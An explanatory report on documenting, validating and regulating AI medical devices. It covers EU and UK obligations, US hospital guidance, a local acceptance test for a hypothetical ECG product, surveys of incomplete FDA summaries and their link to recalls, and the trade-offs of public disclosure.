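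In the EU, the instructions for use will become more detailed in August 2028, when Article 13 of the AI Act starts to apply to medical devices. The manufacturer will have to state the accuracy it tested for, the circumstances that could create risks, the input data the system needs, the ways a person can oversee it, its expected lifetime and how to collect its logs. The manufacturer will have to report performance for specific groups of patients only "when appropriate", so it could argue that a group was too small to report.

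Article 26 legally requires the hospital to follow those instructions, oversee the system and control its input data. A hospital that ran the Disease X software automatically on every heart trace, including those of pacemaker patients, would therefore break the law as well as ignore a warning. If the system seems to present a risk, the hospital must suspend it and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. The article also requires some organisations to tell people when an AI system helps make decisions about them, but that duty covers the Act's list of stand-alone uses and would not normally apply to a medical device like this one.

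England has divided the work between manufacturer and hospital for longer. Under the standard DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT product keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Under DCB0160, the organisation that installs the product does the same for its own setting. Each organisation needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who signs off these documents. The manufacturer's log might include the pacemaker hazard, and the hospital would add that its oldest ECG machines do not mark a pacemaker's pulses, so it takes both to find the problem.

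NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a questionnaire on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability. Manufacturers must provide proof that they have followed DCB0129. The DTAC does not cover whether the product is accurate enough to be worth buying, so a hospital that relied on it alone could buy a secure, well-documented product that misses many of the cases it is meant to detect.

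American hospitals have voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and CHAI. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025, has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing monitoring of quality
- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
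- education and training

Before buying, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The contract should specify who monitors the tool. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, also tells hospitals to request the vendor's model card and to regularly audit the tool for bias themselves. According to 24x7, the Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals.

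This is sensible advice for a hospital with no process, but it includes no sample sizes or pass marks. A committee can therefore follow all seven elements and still not know whether finding 50 of 60 cases is a good result.

### A local acceptance test

The FDA's Disease X card describes a trial before full use. The site installs the software and collects data for a month to find problems with its computer systems and measure how well the software performs on some of its patients. The site can instead supply old records for the assessment.

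1. **Set the pass marks.** The committee writes down what would stop the purchase, and who decides, before anyone sees a result.
2. **Check the connections.** The manufacturer supplies 20 stored traces with their correct scores. If the hospital's installation gives different scores, something between the ECG machine and the model has changed the signal.
3. **Run the software silently.** For a month it reads real traces, but staff can't see the answers. The hospital counts rejected traces and positive results for each machine. At a disease rate of 5%, about 20% of results should be positive.
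4. **Compare with ultrasound.** The hospital runs the software on old traces from patients who had an ultrasound within 30 days, including at least 60 with Disease X.
5. **Start in one clinic.** Staff there get training and see the results. Someone records how often they follow a positive result, and why they ignore the others.
6. **Sign and file.** The record names the software version, the threshold and the machines, and states which changes will require a new test.

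For step 4, a reasonable rule is to reject the software if it finds fewer than 44 of the 60. If its true sensitivity at this hospital is 84%, it will fail by chance about once in 100 tests. If the true figure is 60%, it will fail almost every time. At 70% it would still pass about one time in three, so the test reliably catches only serious local problems. As in the manufacturer's study, patients who had an ultrasound may differ from those the clinic will screen.

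The silent month cannot replace step 4 at a small site. If a clinic records 60 traces a month and 5% of its patients have the disease, it will see about three cases, which is enough to check that the software is connected correctly but too few to measure how well the model detects the disease.

### What smaller hospitals can afford

Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them locally. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that belonged to a larger system were more likely to have made these checks.

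A small hospital can still do steps 2 and 3, which don't require ultrasounds and would take one person perhaps a few days. They would catch an incompatible machine or a wrong setting. For step 4, the hospital could send old ECG traces to the manufacturer but keep the ultrasound results and compare the software's output with them itself, so that the company isn't evaluating its own product. It could also use the results of a larger hospital nearby that has the same ECG machines and similar patients, if that hospital agrees to share them.

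The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest using existing quality and safety committees instead of creating new ones, with more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions than for tools that help with paperwork. They also accept that a vendor may supply the monitoring tools. That is realistic, but someone at the hospital has to read the output, and a hospital that can't spare anyone to do so for a few hours a month should probably not install software that decides who gets a heart scan.

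### Models built in-house

A hospital that trains its own model does not have to rely on a vendor's marketing claims. It can examine all of the training data, which comes from the kind of patients the model will serve. However, nobody outside the development team may ever ask for the documentation. If the engineer who built the model leaves, the hospital may be using a model whose decision threshold no one can explain.

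European hospitals are exempt from some device rules for AI models they build and use themselves, but they still have to justify why no equivalent product on the market would do, and keep documents on the design and performance that an authority could understand. The US position is less settled. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2026 that Congress should regulate models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, but under a separate framework from the rules for commercial devices. Three experts supported the plan, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

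The middle course makes sense. Requiring a full FDA application for each model would stop most hospitals from building any, but an error in an in-house model harms patients just as much as one in a commercial product. The boundary would be hard to draw, though. A community hospital might copy a model from a university hospital, whose patients are sicker. Or a hospital might retrain a commercial model on its own records, as sites have done with Epic's second sepsis model. The vendor's documents then describe a version the hospital no longer uses, and only the hospital can document the new one.

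Until Congress acts, a hospital could apply the same rules to models it builds as to models it buys. The team that built the model would fill in a Model Facts label or an FDA-style card, and a different department would run the acceptance test and have the power to reject the model.

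## How complete published documentation is and whether it helps

The technical file is confidential, so outsiders have to judge an AI device from public summaries, databases, company websites and journal articles. Researchers have reviewed these sources for hundreds of devices and found that most lack facts a hospital would want. They have much less evidence on whether fuller documents would make patients safer.

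### What anyone can look up

In the United States, the type of public document depends on the device's route to market. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) reports that a 510(k) summary typically covers the device, its performance tests and why it is considered equivalent to an older product. A De Novo summary gives the evidence for a new type of device, and for premarket approvals the FDA prepares a longer account of safety and effectiveness. The fuller documents are rare. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an official FDA decision summary for only 46 of 903 AI devices. For most of the others, the public has only a 510(k) summary, which the manufacturer usually writes.

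The FDA also publishes a list of AI devices. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) reports that it contained 1,614 authorisations on 4 September 2026. The FDA compiles the list from public information and warns that it is not exhaustive, so it could miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. The FDA plans to look for ways to mark devices that contain foundation models.

Less documentation is public in Europe. The EU's device regulation requires manufacturers to provide a public summary of safety and clinical results only for implants and class III devices, as *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) explains. The maker of the Disease X software would therefore have to publish one only if the software were classified as class III. When that paper was published, EUDAMED, the EU's device database, showed whether a product was software but not whether it used AI.

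Faults found after sale are easier to trace. The FDA posts adverse event reports and recalls, and European authorities post the safety notices that manufacturers send to users.

### What the summaries leave out

The most detailed survey of American summaries is *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025). It covers 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and July 2023 and records which facts each device's summary contained.

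| Item | Share of summaries that report it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Number of patients or cases | 46.7% |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Any assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.2% |
| Possible risks to health | 6.1% |
| Demographics of the study population | 4.5% |
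| Patient outcomes | 0.4% |

Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 20% of them were sick, as in the Disease X study, a sensitivity of 84% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Only six devices had evidence from a randomised trial.

Demographic information is among the items most often missing, but the exact share depends on what researchers count. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues reviewed 692 devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* and found that 3.6% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity, while 81.6% omitted age. About 18% therefore reported age, four times the share that Lin and colleagues give for demographics as a whole. Lin and colleagues seem to have counted only summaries that gave the racial or ethnic make-up of the study participants.

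In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. In radiology, which accounts for most AI devices, they linked 3 of 1,059 devices to a trial.

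The title is stronger than the method allows. The team found trials through links on FDA summary pages and an automated search of medical articles, so it may have missed some. It counted 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications, whereas Lin and colleagues found 272 in a list half as long. Most of that gap is probably because the team counted only articles about registered trials, while Lin and colleagues counted any article that analysed the device's performance. Even if trials with patient outcomes were several times more common than the survey suggests, they would still be rare.

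*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 class IIb radiology products in Europe. In January 2023, the researchers collected what the companies had made public on their websites, in journals and in EUDAMED, and used it to answer 55 questions about each product. A full answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point. The median score was 29.1% (16 of 55 points), and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%.

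The researchers could identify the inputs and outputs of all 14 products. They found nothing about the training data for seven of them, and they couldn't find out how any of the companies monitored possible bias. Only four products were in EUDAMED, where registration was still voluntary, and only one of those entries contained a warning. Most of the useful information came from journal articles. Products with a published article scored at least 22.7%, and those without one scored at most 11.8%.

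These scores are rough because one researcher assigned them all, spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website, and left out articles without a co-author from the company. An independent hospital's evaluation would therefore not have raised a product's score, although a buyer might trust it more than the company's own.

Eye-imaging products seem to have more published evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covered 36 of them, 35 with EU approval, and found published performance results for 29. But the studies recorded ethnicity for only 21% of their datasets and age for 52%, and researchers independent of the manufacturer ran 37% of the studies.

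*Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care* (2024) reports less public evidence for tools found only in FDA or EU registers than for tools found in journals. The method partly explains this difference, because any tool found in a journal has at least one article about it.

### Whether guidance changed anything

In 2021 the FDA called for more transparency about AI devices and better monitoring of safety and bias. Lin and colleagues compared devices authorised before 2021 with later ones.

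| | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 or later (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Put test or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Assessed demographic bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Stated whether data were retrospective or prospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Had a peer-reviewed article | 43.7% | 31.9% |
| Reported results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |

Reporting on bias improved a lot, although four out of five newer summaries still had nothing on it. Journal articles may have become less common only because newer products have had less time to appear in one. That can't explain the fall in safety assessments, because the summary comes out soon after the FDA's decision. Those may have fallen because the products changed. Some older assessments covered electrical safety or materials that touch the skin, and a program that runs on an ordinary hospital computer needs neither test.

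This comparison cannot separate the effect of the FDA's call from that of other events around 2021, including a wave of research on bias in medical AI. It also ends in July 2023, before the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommended fuller summaries. Repeating the survey on devices from 2025 and 2026 would show whether manufacturers have followed the guidance while it is still a draft.

### What a missing item can mean

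A summary that omits the number of patients studied would get the same score whether the manufacturer ran a large study and left the number out or ran no study on patients at all. Lui and Wang point out that when a summary does not mention a subject, this does not prove that reviewers ignored it. Labelling does not supply the missing information either. Lin and colleagues also checked the instructions for use and found nothing relevant to their analysis.

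Some items do not apply to every device. Diagnostic sensitivity, for example, means little for the PET scanners on the list that use AI to correct for a patient's breathing, because they improve an image without diagnosing anything. The share of summaries that report sensitivity, 24%, would be higher if the survey had counted only devices that detect a disease.

A high score can also mislead, because these surveys check whether a fact is present, not whether it is correct. The FDA's Disease X summary would score well on most items in the first table, though it gives the software's sensitivity as 84% in one place and 87% in another.

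The FDA could settle the main uncertainty with fairly little work, because it holds both the submissions and the summaries. Its staff could check the submissions for 50 devices whose summaries lack demographic data. If 45 of the submissions contain the data, the problem is mostly that the data aren't being published, and a better summary template would solve much of it. If only ten do, many companies never collected the data, and a template would not help.

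### Recalls and missing studies

The best-known evidence that documentation matters for safety comes from recalls. In US law, a recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times, and 43% of the recalls began within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

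The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA summary reported no clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware, which could matter a great deal. In the data that Ren and colleagues analysed, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine but only 2.1% of stand-alone programs.

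Hardware alone could produce such a result. In a hypothetical group of 240 scanners and 660 programs, the recall rate is 12% for scanners and 2% for programs. 60% of the scanners and 20% of the programs have no clinical study, and having a study makes no difference to the risk of recall.

| | Devices | Expected recalls | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study | 144 scanners, 132 programs | 19.9 | 7.2% |
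| Clinical study | 96 scanners, 528 programs | 22.1 | 3.5% |

In this example, the odds of recall are about 2.1 times as high for devices without a study, purely because scanners are less likely to have one. Hardware could therefore explain a good part of the real figure, but the example does not show that it does, because the shares of scanners and programs with studies are invented.

Lin and colleagues list reasons for recalls such as low battery life and grease that left marks on head scans, neither of which a description of the training data would have prevented. However, Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, and a clinical study might well have caught some of them. A few recalls concerned documents. One manufacturer recalled a device because its labelling lacked precautionary statements, and another because it had not documented its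 quality procedures well enough.

Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push such companies to launch too early. Listed companies may also sell more units to more hospitals, which then report more faults. Or they may have larger departments looking for problems, which would make them safer to buy from than companies that never notice their products' faults.

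Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, and the association between lacking a clinical performance study and being recalled shrank. Before adjustment, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a study and 2.6% of those with one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, lists a reported clinical study for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices. After adjustment, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology machine with AI was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one.

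The hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high for devices with no public information on the subject as for devices with a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one. The paper still counts the lack of public information as a risk factor because its threshold was only an 80% probability that the hazard was higher. The method may also understate the link. It pulls weak associations towards zero, and it adjusts for problems that users reported after sale, which may be how a missing study leads to a recall.

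If devices without a published study tend to have more recalls, a hospital can reasonably treat a missing study as a warning sign, even if the missing study doesn't cause the recalls. The sign is weak, though, because manufacturers had recalled fewer than one in twelve of those devices. A regulator that wants to prevent recalls by requiring more documentation needs to know that the documentation itself reduces them, and neither study can show that.

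### Testing the documentation itself

None of the surveys above was an experiment that gave some devices or buyers better documents than others and compared the results. The closest evidence is research on labels for AI heart devices, presented at an FDA meeting in January 2026. *From assistance to autonomy* reports that patients' trust rose by 14% to 19%, and their willingness to use a device by 13% to 18%, when they learned about the device's approval, its performance, the doctor's oversight and the benefit of the AI.

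All four of those facts are likely to reassure people, so the result is unsurprising. It shows that labels can change people's minds, but a good label should also lower trust in a bad device. A study could test this by giving people labels for an accurate product and an inaccurate one and checking whether they prefer the accurate one.

Measuring the effect on recalls would be much harder. If better documentation halved the share of devices with a recall from 6.3% to 3.15%, a trial would need about 1,420 devices, split into two equal groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The FDA would need more than four years to authorise that many at last year's rate of 335, and the researchers would then have to wait for the recalls.

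A trial on purchasing committees would be more practical. Researchers could give each committee documents for three fictitious products, one of which the manufacturer had tested only on patients unlike the hospital's own. Half the committees would get typical summaries and half would get full ones. If 50% of the committees with typical summaries chose the unsuitable product, compared with 25% of those with full summaries, about 58 committees in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The trial would measure decisions and not patients' health, but it would provide better evidence than anything available now.

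### The case for secrecy

Manufacturers' main argument against publishing more is that a rival could copy their work. This is convincing for some parts of the file. The Disease X maker paid to collect and label 30,000 patients' records, and a competitor that had the finished parameters could sell the same product without doing any of that work. A competitor could also copy the system prompt of a product built on a language model in seconds.

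The trade-secret argument is much less convincing for test results. A rival cannot build anything from knowing that the software found 82.9% of cases in Black patients. Vara and Transpara both look for breast cancer in mammograms. Fehr and colleagues could find out how people had annotated Vara's training images, but not Transpara's, so at least one company in that market evidently did not consider this information too valuable to publish.

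Another worry, less openly stated, is that disclosing weaknesses loses sales. If one manufacturer reports that its device works less well in older patients and a competitor reports nothing, a hurried buyer may choose the competitor. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors value FDA clearance more than evidence of clinical benefit, and that payment rules cover cleared devices whether or not such evidence exists. A company that volunteers more information therefore takes a risk for little reward. This makes voluntary disclosure unreliable, but it is a weak argument against requiring every manufacturer to disclose.

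Patient privacy rarely justifies withholding information, because a summary needs only totals, not individual records. If a group is so small that readers could identify its members, the manufacturer can combine data from several hospitals in one row.

Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. Suppose an engineer and a regulatory specialist each spend two weeks on a full public summary, at €100 an hour. Their 160 hours would cost €16,000, which is €80 per customer for a company with 200 hospitals and €3,200 for one with five. But withholding the facts would also take time. If each of the larger company's hospitals spent two hours asking for them, and the company spent an hour answering each request, the total would be 600 hours.

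Those figures assume that the facts already exist. Collecting missing data costs far more. Testing the Disease X software properly in American Indian and Alaska Native people would take about 1,500 extra patients, which at €300 each would cost €450,000. Part of the resistance to disclosure may come from this cost, since a company that has to publish a blank row will come under pressure to fill it.

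Lui and Wang, who favour openness, raise another objection. They suggest that a dense technical summary can look complete without helping anyone ask whether a device is fair or who is responsible when it fails. They present this as an untested hypothesis. If they are right, adding 20 more fields to the template could make the problem worse.

### What to publish and what to keep

The argument for disclosure is that it helps buyers and outside researchers. A hospital cannot choose between two products without knowing which patients the manufacturers tested them on, and outside researchers sometimes find problems that a manufacturer missed, as the University of Michigan did when it tested the first Epic sepsis model. But the Michigan researchers could run that test because their hospital already used the software. No public document could have replaced that access, so independent checking depends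 on access to the device as well as on documentation.

A reasonable way to divide the file is by how much each item would help a buyer and how much it would help a rival.

| Item | Help to a buyer | Help to a rival | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients, sites and subgroup results | High | Low | Public summary |
| Results at other thresholds, share of rejected inputs | High | Low | Public summary |
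| Size, years, region and machines of the training data | Moderate | Low | Public summary |
| Names of the hospitals that supplied training data | Low | Moderate | Regulator, and buyers under a confidentiality agreement |
| Annotation protocol and pre-processing | Low | High | Regulator or notified body |
| Parameters, code and system prompt | Very low | Very high | Technical file |

It is harder to decide whether manufacturers should publish the names of the hospitals that supplied training data. A hospital needs to know whether it supplied data before it runs its own test, because it may otherwise test the software on patients whose data was used to train it. The manufacturer could tell the hospital privately without publishing the list.

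Lui and Wang propose similar compromises. A manufacturer could protect commercial details by giving ranges or totals, as long as readers still have what they need to interpret the device safely. The manufacturer would also list in the public summary which patients, sites and machines nobody has assessed, and update the summary when the evidence changes. For Disease X, the line on pacemakers could read "not tested" without revealing commercial details.

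Independent registries can help readers compare products. Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands runs one for radiology products, which Fehr and colleagues used to find the 14 products they studied. When every company gets the same questions, readers can see which ones a company left unanswered, but the registry still depends on the companies' answers.

An independent laboratory could avoid that problem. It would hold several thousand heart traces with matching ultrasounds, run every competing product on them and publish the results by age, sex, race and machine. Buyers would get comparable figures, and manufacturers would not have to reveal anything about their models. The laboratory would need funding. It would also have to replace its traces regularly and limit how often each company could submit a product, to keep manufacturers from tuning their models to the test traces.
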